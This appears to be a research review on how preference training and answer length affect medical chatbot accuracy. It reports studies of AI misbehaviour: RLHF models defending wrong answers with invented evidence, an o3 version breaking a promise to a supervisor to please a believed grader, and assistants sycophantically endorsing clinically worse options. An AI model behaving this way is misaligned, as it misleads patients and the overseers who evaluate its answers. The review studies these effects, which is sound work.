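Reward models also give higher scores to confident wording. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on answers with and without the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. This matches the bias against uncertain wording that Zhou and colleagues found among human raters. Such a bias would penalise the kind of hedge that helped people with medical questions.

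Preference training can also reward formatting. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters and reward models favoured lists, bold text, links and emojis. On MedArena, bold text also made clinicians more likely to choose an answer, but lists made them less likely to choose it.

However, preference training doesn't always make a model use a rewarded feature more often. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters and reward models favoured sentences that use the phrase "rather than", and that recent commercial models use it heavily. But the Tülu model used it no more after DPO than before.

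Confidence may behave similarly until a developer tries to correct another trait, such as length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models. Ordinary RLHF did not change the model's stated confidence. When they added a length penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens as the penalty increased, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less reliable as a guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on trivia questions also fell.

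This is probably because hedges add length. A length penalty rewards the assistant for dropping them, and the reward model gives higher scores to the more confident text that remains. The rise was small, and the experiment used only one small model. But Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none had measured how confident the resulting assistant sounded. A developer who penalised length in a medical assistant could therefore get a shorter paracetamol answer that gives the wrong limit without suggesting the reader check with a pharmacist.

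## Are longer medical answers less accurate?

A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it is more likely to contain a mistake even if each claim is just as reliable. There is also evidence from outside medicine that claims become less reliable as a model writes more. But in the medical studies that measured both length and correctness, length did not reliably predict accuracy, and very short answers have their own problems.

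### Errors per claim and errors per answer

The claim-level error rate is the share of individual factual statements that are wrong. The response-level error rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one wrong statement. If an answer makes n claims, each has the same probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model makes ten claims per answer with a 2% error rate per claim, 18.3% of its answers contain at least one error. If a new model cuts the error rate per claim by 23%, to 1.54%, but makes 30% more claims, or 13 per answer, 18.3% of its answers still contain at least one error.

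The effect is larger when answers differ a lot in length. If the three-line paracetamol answer contains six claims, the 300-word one contains 30, and each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, then 11% of answers as short as the first would contain at least one mistake, compared with 45% of answers as long as the second.

Which rate matters more depends on what the patient does with the answer. A patient who only wants the daily limit needs that one claim to be right, however many other claims the answer makes, while a patient who follows all the advice is exposed to every error in it. Neither rate accounts for severity, so a wrong date for the drug's discovery counts as much as a wrong dose.

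Errors also tend to cluster on difficult questions, which lowers the response-level rate. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine of ten questions but gets 20% of its claims wrong on the tenth. Its overall error rate per claim is 2%, but only 8.9% of its ten-claim answers contain an error, about half of what the formula gives for evenly spread errors. Evaluators have to measure both rates because one can't be calculated reliably from the other.

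OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer.

If GPT-5.5's claims were literally "23% more likely to be correct", then at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because GPT-5.5's accuracy can't exceed 100%. That is possible, because OpenAI chose conversations that were especially prone to errors. If OpenAI instead means that claims were 23% less likely to be wrong, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 made roughly a quarter more claims per answer.

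A model can fit more claims into an answer of the same length, which can raise its response-level error rate. On OpenAI's HealthBench test, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters, about the same as GPT-5.4's 2,275.

### When the same model writes more

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model's twentieth claim is as reliable as its first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changing only the requested length. A program split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support them. Its verdicts matched human checkers' 89% of the time.

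In 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the claims had support, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words. The error rate per claim rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, and the number of claims presumably rose too. If a 100-word biography makes ten claims and a 500-word one makes 50, and errors are independent, 43% of the short biographies and 99% of the long ones would contain at least one error. The true gap is probably smaller, because errors are likely to cluster in biographies of obscure people.

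The researchers tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** They changed a fact in the opening sentence to make it wrong, then let the model continue. Accuracy after that sentence was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. An error made another one slightly more likely in the very next claim (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect faded after that.
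- **A long text confuses the model.** They asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after an earlier section of varying length. The accuracy of the career section stayed at about 92.5%.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when the model wrote at length on a single topic and 88.3% when it split the words between both.

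Only the last explanation fits the results well. Zhao and colleagues call it facts exhaustion, meaning that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to use less reliable details.

If the same thing happens in medicine, longer answers should lose more accuracy on some subjects than on others. The standard advice on paracetamol probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model could write several accurate paragraphs before running out of facts. It might run out much sooner on a rare disease. The same experiment gives some support for this. When GPT-4o described general subjects, such as the Hendra virus, instead of people, accuracy fell only from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. However, the experiment used one model from 2024, and a model that looks things up as it writes may not run out of facts in the same way.

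### Medical answers of different lengths

The drug-information study *Human vs. artificial intelligence* seems at first to show that longer answers are worse. It compared physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to 70 questions that a German hospital's drug information centre received in 2023. The centre's physicians wrote a median of 77 words, and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, wrote 186. Three doctors with different amounts of experience checked the replies for wrong information.

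The formula gives a rough idea of how much of the difference could be due to length. ChatGPT's median answer was 2.4 times as long as the physicians'. The last column shows how many of ChatGPT's answers would have contained an error if it had made 2.4 times as many claims as the physicians and each claim had been as reliable as theirs.

| Evaluator's experience | Physicians' answers with an error | ChatGPT's answers with an error | Expected for ChatGPT from length alone |
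|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.7% | 45.7% | 13% |
| 4 years | 7.1% | 32.9% | 16% |
| 23 years | 17.1% | 55.7% | 36% |

Whichever evaluator is right, ChatGPT made far more errors than you would expect from the length of its answers. Its worst mistakes also seem to come from gaps in knowledge. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. Either mistake could have appeared in a shorter answer. The physicians' worst errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that taking aspirin with another blood thinner increases the risk of bleeding.

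The comparison was also unequal. The physicians typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on a reply, and a senior colleague approved it. The evaluators recognised nearly all of ChatGPT's answers as AI-written, which may have made them look harder for mistakes. They also often disagreed about which answers contained mistakes.

Among chatbots, the longest answers are not always the least accurate. Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, took 195 questions from callers to a clinic in Melbourne. Nurses answered 98.5% of them correctly. The summary notes of their answers had a median of 25 words, but the callers heard more than that on the phone. The researchers then tested three chatbots, all based on GPT-3.5, on the 192 questions that the nurses had answered correctly.

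| Chatbot | Median length (words) | Correct, all questions | Correct, general sexual health | Correct, about the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 83 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| Alice | 105 | 85.2% | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| ChatGPT | 137 | 64.8% | 82.2% | 39.3% |

Access to information explains these results better than length does. Alice and Azure had material from the clinic's website and Australian guidelines, while ChatGPT had neither, so it did badly on questions about things like opening hours. Azure could use only the supplied material and could not answer some questions. On the 168 questions it could answer, it was correct 79.2% of the time, close to Alice's 83.9%.

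Newer models show no consistent pattern either. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 948 questions from patients on the r/AskDocs forum, including follow-up questions. GPT-4o graded each answer against the reply of a verified medical professional. The professionals' replies averaged 62 words.

| Model | Average length (words) | Fully correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
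| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 227 | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 264 | 18.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 323 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 330 | 12.9% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 | 386 | 41.2% | 11.3% |

GPT-5 wrote the longest answers and scored best, but Gemini and Llama wrote nearly as much and scored worst. Munnangi and Savage also compared long and short answers from the same model. For GPT-5 and Gemini, length had almost no correlation with quality (less than 0.02 in either direction). For GPT-4o, longer answers scored very slightly worse (a correlation of −0.09). The grading took off marks for missing warnings as well as for false statements, so a longer answer could have gained marks for completeness while losing them for errors. Munnangi and Savage had not yet checked GPT-4o's grades against physicians' ratings.

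A long answer can also look well supported and still be wrong. *Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* (2026) compared three AI systems' answers about Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder. The systems agreed with the medical guideline about equally often, but the one with the shortest answers most consistently gave references that readers could verify. The only answer that contradicted the guideline included a detailed explanation and several references, and it attributed a recommendation to the guideline that the guideline doesn't make.

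### Five chatbots and medical misinformation

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues examined the accuracy, readability and tone of chatbot answers in a 2026 study in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, they gave five chatbots 50 questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The questions included "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Meta AI with Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2.

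Two experts in each field rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer was "problematic" if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The experts rated 30% of answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

Nearly all the answers sounded confident and had few caveats, so readers couldn't use tone to tell the good half from the bad half. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Every chatbot's answers averaged a college reading level, which would make them harder for many patients to judge.

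Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes that these questions typically asked for a list, while closed questions often had a single correct answer. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something wrong, as the formula predicts. But "Which supplements are best for overall health?" is also a worse question than "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?", because it assumes that healthy people need supplements. The study can't separate the effect of asking for a list from the effect of asking a worse question.

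The 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often current chatbots mislead patients. The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and all five models are now old. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a November 2026 study of wrist injuries, found that Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made an inaccurate or misleading statement in four of 11 answers. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none, and their answers were generally easier to read. But with only 11 answers from each, the true share of their answers containing such a statement could still be above 20%.

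### Why longer answers can look worse or better than they are

Comparisons between sources can't show that length causes errors, because the sources also differ in knowledge. The physicians in the drug-information study had reference works, time and a reviewer. ChatGPT had none of these and wrote more. Shortening its answers to 77 words would not have fixed its lack of knowledge about tazobactam.

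Question difficulty can make long answers look less accurate even within a single model, when length itself has no effect. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, whatever the length of its answer. If 80 of its 100 short answers are to easy questions and 80 of its 100 long answers are to hard ones, it will get 10 short answers and 25 long ones wrong, a 2.5-fold difference due entirely to question difficulty.

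Checking answers for errors can bias the results in the opposite direction. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that an automated error detector was less likely to catch errors in longer medical answers. The correlation was weak (−0.16), but length accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the differences in detection between the models that wrote the answers. If human checkers have the same difficulty, studies will underestimate the error rates of long answers.

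### What short answers leave out

The accuracy of a medical answer can depend heavily on what it leaves out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used physicians' rubrics to score Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on health questions. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, and stated errors for 11%. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a review of orthodontic chatbots, found that openly dangerous advice was uncommon, but that several studies cautioned that omitted warnings and oversimplification could cause harm.

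Summaries can still contain serious errors. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific wrong or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The AI Overviews contained at least one such claim for 22.2% of these questions.

Telling a model to be brief can also make it more likely to accept a false assumption. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, asked 17 models questions based on satirical news stories, as if the stories were true. Some prompts told the model to answer briefly, and others gave no instruction about length. The instruction to be brief significantly reduced resistance to the false stories in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. The affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant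 change.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that models need space to point out a false assumption, explain it and give the correct information. That can't be the whole explanation, because "no such plan exists" takes only four words. An instruction to answer in a few words may also make the model treat the question as a request for a name or a number. In the paracetamol example, a patient might ask how to space out their twelve tablets a day, and a direct, concise answer such as "two every four hours" would endorse an overdose.

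The experiment did not test brevity on medical questions, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may not be much better, though. In December 2025, the company behind the benchmark found that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months before (Giskard, 2025).

Chatbots' answers may still be longer than necessary. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited AI-written replies to patients generally found them accurate and complete, but said the replies often took several paragraphs to give one or two sentences' worth of information.

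Whether expanding a short answer makes it less accurate seems to depend on the model. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) tested models that rewrote physicians' replies to make them more empathetic. When the original was under 200 characters, the rewrites contained on average 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts. When it was over 600 characters, the models added almost none. Mistral's model did worst on short replies, where only 65% of the facts in its rewrites were well grounded, compared with 88% for long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts to short replies, but 90% to 95% of the facts in its rewrites were well grounded, whatever the length of the original.

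## Does preference training lower medical accuracy?

Preference training can lower or raise accuracy, depending mostly on why one answer was preferred over another. Training usually improved accuracy when the preferred answer was the correct one, but when it was the one that persuaded or pleased people, accuracy usually did not improve and sometimes fell. There is little medical evidence, and no published study appears to have trained an assistant on real patients' preferences and measured its medical accuracy before and after.

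The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after preference training. Experiments that change a model's manner with other kinds of training are less direct, because preference training might not have produced the same change. Tests of finished assistants are the weakest evidence about the cause, because companies rarely release the intermediate versions needed for that comparison.

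### Training on approval, grades and persuasion

RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested small models before and after this training. One model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and gave arguments for its answers. Another wrote programs.

For the passages, the researchers ran RLHF with two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the quick checks people had made in a pilot study. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more when they were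 right.

| | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Passages, argument reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +18.3 points |

RLHF did not lower accuracy here, as the share of correct answers hardly changed. But the trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and people accepted far more of those wrong answers. With the argument reward, evaluators choosing between the two answers did worse than chance.

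The researchers also tried rewarding correctness. The model then gave more correct answers, but evaluators' approval barely rose, so a developer who looked only at approval would have chosen the misleading model.

Some of this should apply to medicine. A well-argued wrong answer can earn a high reward whenever raters don't have time to check it, and the clinicians on MedArena typically spent less than a minute on two long answers. But the study's evaluators had almost no chance to check properly, because reading a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour, whereas a rater who doubts a paracetamol dose can look it up in seconds. The study's models were also small, and each learned a single task.

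Models may also learn to do what they have been led to believe a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the second swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

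The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. On 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the late version was also more sensitive to the grader on average, though the trend varied by test.

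The study can't show that preference training makes medical answers worse, because it did not measure factual accuracy and this run trained the model's capabilities rather than fitting it to human preferences. It does suggest that a grader's criteria matter more as training goes on. If a medical grader favours thoroughness, a model that has learned to track what graders favour might give a thorough answer where a short one would be safer.

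The clearest loss of accuracy appears in a study of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for assigned positions in conversations with nearly 77,000 UK adults and measured how far people's opinions moved. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict that movement. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored as most persuasive.

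With open Llama models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not clearly change persuasiveness. The reward model only selected replies and did not change the chatbot itself, but RLHF pushes a model towards the same kind of high-scoring reply.

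The errors seem to have been a side effect of saying more. Selection added about one checkable claim per conversation. In the most persuasive set-ups, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, GPT-4o's claims also became less reliable as it wrote more.

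The same study found a much larger drop in accuracy between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The researchers treat the two versions as the same size and assume they differ only in their later training. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so nobody outside the company can attribute the drop to preference training.

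Medical AI assistants aren't normally instructed to win an argument, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of any effect in medicine. The mechanism could still apply if patients find answers with more facts more convincing. A reward based on their reactions would then favour adding facts, including ones the model is less sure of.

### Evidence from counselling and medical images

Preference training has made chatbot counsellors gentler but worse at serving the purpose of the conversation. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, studied motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit such as drinking. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should respect the client's view but keep the change under discussion.

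The researchers used DPO to train three small open models on pairs of replies in which the rejected one was confrontational, for example because it argued or lectured. An LLM judge then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's in 142 conversations. A result of 50% means no change.

| Model | Trained version kept to the goal better | Trained version respected the client's position better |
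|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |

All three models became worse at keeping to the goal, and two became better at building rapport. In one conversation, a client said they didn't drink many beers in a row, only five or six over a whole evening. The original model answered that this can still be binge drinking. The trained model called it a good point and said that what matters is how the drinking happens, not the total. Its reply was about the same length, but it left out a reasonable health warning and endorsed the client's excuse.

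Lowering β, which weakens the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, made the trade-off steeper, as expected mathematically. With β at 0.05 instead of 0.5, Qwen3-8B's replies kept to the goal better in only 26% of comparisons and respected the client's position better in 73%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to preference optimization, because instructing Qwen3-8B to respect the client's position raised rapport to 81% and left persistence at 45%. But the difference between 45% and 40% could be due to chance. Persistence also fell to 35% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on good replies alone, without rejected ones, so the loss doesn't seem specific to preference training.

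The measurements are also shaky. Three people with counselling training often disagreed about persistence, although their majority agreed with the LLM judge in 76% of the comparisons they could decide. Persistence toward a goal also isn't the same as medical accuracy, but the beer example shows how losing persistence can reduce accuracy.

In models that interpret medical images, preference training can shorten answers without making them more accurate. Expert comparisons are expensive, so researchers often treat a dataset's reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out that the reference answers are often shorter and more structured. After direct preference optimization (DPO) on such pairs, a model learned the style of the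 references instead of their content. It wrote answers of about the same length as the references and became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

One word, such as "left" or "right", can determine whether a chest X-ray report is correct, but DPO gives that word no special weight. The researchers therefore made minimal edits to the model's own answers, so that the preferred and rejected versions differed only in the clinical details, and rewarded only those details. They compared how much training had raised each of three models' probability for the medical words in correct reports. Their method raised it most in 59.0% of reports, and ordinary DPO in 14.0%.

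Ordinary DPO did better on standard tests than that failure would suggest. The researchers measured accuracy on open questions and on closed ones, which have a limited set of possible answers.

| Model and test | Closed questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, SLAKE | 70.3% → 79.4% | 47.5% → 55.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, VQA-RAD | 68.6% → 71.7% | 40.5% → 39.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, SLAKE | 76.6% → 82.4% | 56.2% → 50.8% |
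| Qwen3-VL-4B, VQA-RAD | 64.8% → 67.4% | 40.0% → 38.9% |

Accuracy on closed questions rose in all four cases, but accuracy on open questions fell in three. This pattern is worth noting because patients mostly ask open questions, but two of the falls are only about one point and could easily be due to chance.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Fine-tuning a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. The models' error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points.

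As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. Length did not cause them either, since the warm answers were shorter than the originals (734 characters against 877) and adjusting for length barely changed the result. Most of the warm models also did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The warm training apparently made them less reliable in conversation without removing their knowledge.

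Warmth also made the models more sycophantic. When users stated a wrong belief along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was also wider than usual when users said they were sad. A message from a worried patient who assumes twelve paracetamol tablets a day is fine combines a wrong belief with distress.

The warmth training did not use preferences, so it is indirect evidence about preference training. But evaluators have often rated chatbots' medical answers as more empathetic than doctors', and if raters reward empathy, preference training could also make a model warmer. It is unknown whether the model would then lose as much accuracy, because raters can vote against answers with errors they notice, whereas the warmth training did not penalise errors.

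Current assistants give way to users on medical questions. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases in which someone seeks advice for a child, an elderly parent or an animal. The caregiver asked neutrally in some conversations and said they wanted a clinically worse option in others, while the facts of the case stayed the same. Each conversation lasted up to five turns.

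Most of the seven models gave appropriate first answers to neutral questions in 88% to 96% of cases. Those answers turned into inappropriate advice more often after a stated preference for the worse option than after neutral follow-up questions, by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases by its first reply, 42.0% by its second and 70.2% by its fifth. In one case, it raised clinical objections but still offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who spits up.

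Requesting the worse option raised the rate more than the way the caregiver communicated. Without that request, emotional pressure, appeals to authority and other ways of communicating raised the rate by only 2.0 to 6.9 points on average. Combining the request with practical constraints had a particularly large effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it raised the rate from 33.9% for the request alone to 65.2%.

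An LLM judged the advice, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of the conversations also found more inappropriate advice when caregivers preferred the worse option. The cause is harder to establish, because Mishra and colleagues tested only finished models. Preference training may have taught the models to defer to users, as a reward based on users' thumbs-up helped do in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but instruction fine-tuning could also have done so. Sycophancy varied widely between models, which shows that training an assistant doesn't have to produce this much of it.

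### When the preferred answer is the correct one

Preference training has improved medical question answering when the comparisons rewarded accuracy. Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RGPO*, had a small model, Gemma 2B, write several chains of reasoning for each medical question. An LLM judge scored each chain for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy, and the researchers combined the scores by multiplying them:

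score = coverage × accuracy × (1 − redundancy)

Because the scores multiply, high coverage can't fully make up for low accuracy. Suppose the judge gives the long paracetamol answer 0.9 for coverage, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.4 for redundancy. That answer scores 0.16, while a short answer with 0.7 for coverage, 1.0 for accuracy and 0.1 for redundancy scores 0.63. The score reflects the wrong dose only if the judge notices it.

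The researchers used the scores to filter and improve the reasoning, then compared several ways of training on it. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research, and MedQA contains exam questions about diagnosis.

| Training | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.6% | 36.1% |
| Fine-tuning on improved reasoning | 57.4% | 37.1% |
| DPO on improved reasoning | 59.9% | 38.3% |
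| RGPO, which learns from full rankings | 60.2% | 42.4% |

The fairest comparison is with fine-tuning on the improved reasoning, because the last three methods all used it. DPO gained 2.5 points on PubMedQA and 1.2 on MedQA, and RGPO gained 2.8 and 5.3. RGPO's own results varied by about 1.5 points between repeated runs, so some of the smaller gains may be noise. When the researchers trained on rankings without improving the reasoning first, accuracy was about the same as with fine-tuning only (56.1% and 35.2%). Preference training therefore seems to have helped only when combined with a quality check.

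The label is even clearer in medical calculation, since a program can check the answer. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, taught models to write short scripts that calculate values such as kidney function or an equivalent drug dose. They fine-tuned the models on correct scripts, collected about 1,500 scripts that were still wrong, and paired each with the correct version, which was always labeled as preferred.

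| Training of Llama 3 8B | Calculations correct |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct scripts | 54.4% |
| Followed by ordinary DPO | 41.4% |
| Followed by DPO with continued fine-tuning | 46.3% |
| Followed by the researchers' weighted DPO | 55.3% |

Ordinary DPO made the model much less accurate even though every label was right. A likely reason is that DPO's loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. Suppose the correct script and a wrong one each start with a probability of 40%. If training lowers them to 20% and 2%, the loss falls, because the correct script is now ten times as likely as the wrong one. But other scripts now have the remaining 78%, and many of them may also be wrong.

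The weighted version concentrates on pairs that the model has trouble telling apart. For easier pairs, it directly raises the probability of the correct script. It got about ten more answers right out of 1,048 than fine-tuning alone, which could be chance. Another model, Mistral 7B, gained slightly more, going from 57.9% to 59.7%. On dosage questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 65.0%, but Mistral's stayed at 45.0%. When the researchers sorted the faulty scripts by hand, minor errors had fallen from 360 to 312 and substantial ones had risen from 87 to 144.

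In *Empathy by Design* (2025), DPO for patient-style healthcare conversations improved factual consistency by about 7% to 10% and lowered the reading level from grade 12.7 to 12.0. The researchers say this happened without explicit supervision of facts, which would mean that training on a preference for good communication can also improve accuracy. However, they measured factual consistency with automatic scores, including an LLM judge and a text-similarity measure. Such scores can rise when a model's wording improves, so this is weaker evidence than a higher share of correct answers.

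### What the preference label records

The results differ mainly because a preference label records which answer was preferred but not why. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) proposes fixing this by checking the facts in both answers and reversing the label before training if a wrong answer was preferred to a right one.

*FLAME* (2024) shows how much the effects of preference training on the same starting model depend on which answers are labelled as better. Using DPO to improve instruction following produced answers that beat the original model's in 72.9% of comparisons, but they were long and contained more factual errors. Training only on preferences for factual answers improved instruction following less. Combining both kinds of preference made the model better at following instructions and more factual than the original.

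*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It used DPO on automatically generated rankings of answers by factuality. The resulting model had a 40% lower rate of factual errors on medical questions than Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained from the same family of models with RLHF. Both models learned from preferences, so preference training alone can't explain the difference, although other parts of their training also differed.

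| Why answers were preferred | Study | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| People approved of them | Wen and colleagues | Almost unchanged |
| They followed instructions well | *FLAME* | Lower |
| They were reference answers | Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues | Mixed |
| A judge found them accurate, complete and concise | Hsu and colleagues | Higher |
| They gave the correct result | Ming and colleagues | Slightly higher with weighted DPO, much lower with ordinary DPO |
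| They were more factual | *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* | Higher than with general RLHF |

The mathematics of RLHF explains why a preference for style sometimes does harm and sometimes doesn't. Count an answer's accuracy as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a small amount of training, the ideal solution implies:

change in accuracy ≈ covariance of accuracy and reward ÷ β

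Covariance is positive if answers with higher rewards tend to be right, negative if they tend to be wrong, and zero if there is no such tendency. It is calculated over the answers that the model already gives before preference training.

Suppose an assistant gives the correct paracetamol limit in 80% of its answers, and half of all its answers sound confident. Raters always choose the confident answer, whatever dose it gives. Strong training on their choices changes the mix so that nearly every answer sounds confident, but it doesn't change the assistant's medical knowledge. If the confident answers were already right 80% of the time, accuracy stays at 80%. If they were right 75% of the time and the hesitant ones 85%, accuracy falls to about 75%. If those rates were reversed, accuracy rises to about 85%.

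Real training is more complicated than this. A model can learn to write kinds of answers it almost never gave before, and the evidence the model invented in Wen and colleagues' experiment may be an example. A method can also fail even when the labels are right, as the result with ordinary DPO shows.

Still, the formula gives some reason to expect that training on clinicians' votes would help accuracy more than harm it. In the votes that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, clinicians nearly always chose the answer they had scored as more accurate, so a reward model trained on those votes should favour accuracy where clinicians can see a difference. The effect on errors that clinicians overlook depends on whether answers that look clearer and more complete contain more of them. Studies of medical answers have not found a consistent link between length and accuracy, so training could make these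 errors more or less common.

### Patients' own preferences

Patients would probably vote for accurate answers less reliably than clinicians do, because they are less able to spot a wrong dose. Nobody appears to have tested how training on patients' votes affects medical accuracy. The closest study, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), used GPT-5 to simulate 100 patients with different backgrounds and preferences. For each of 2,379 questions, 50 of these simulated patients ranked five replies, and the researchers turned the rankings into pairs of best and worst replies for training.

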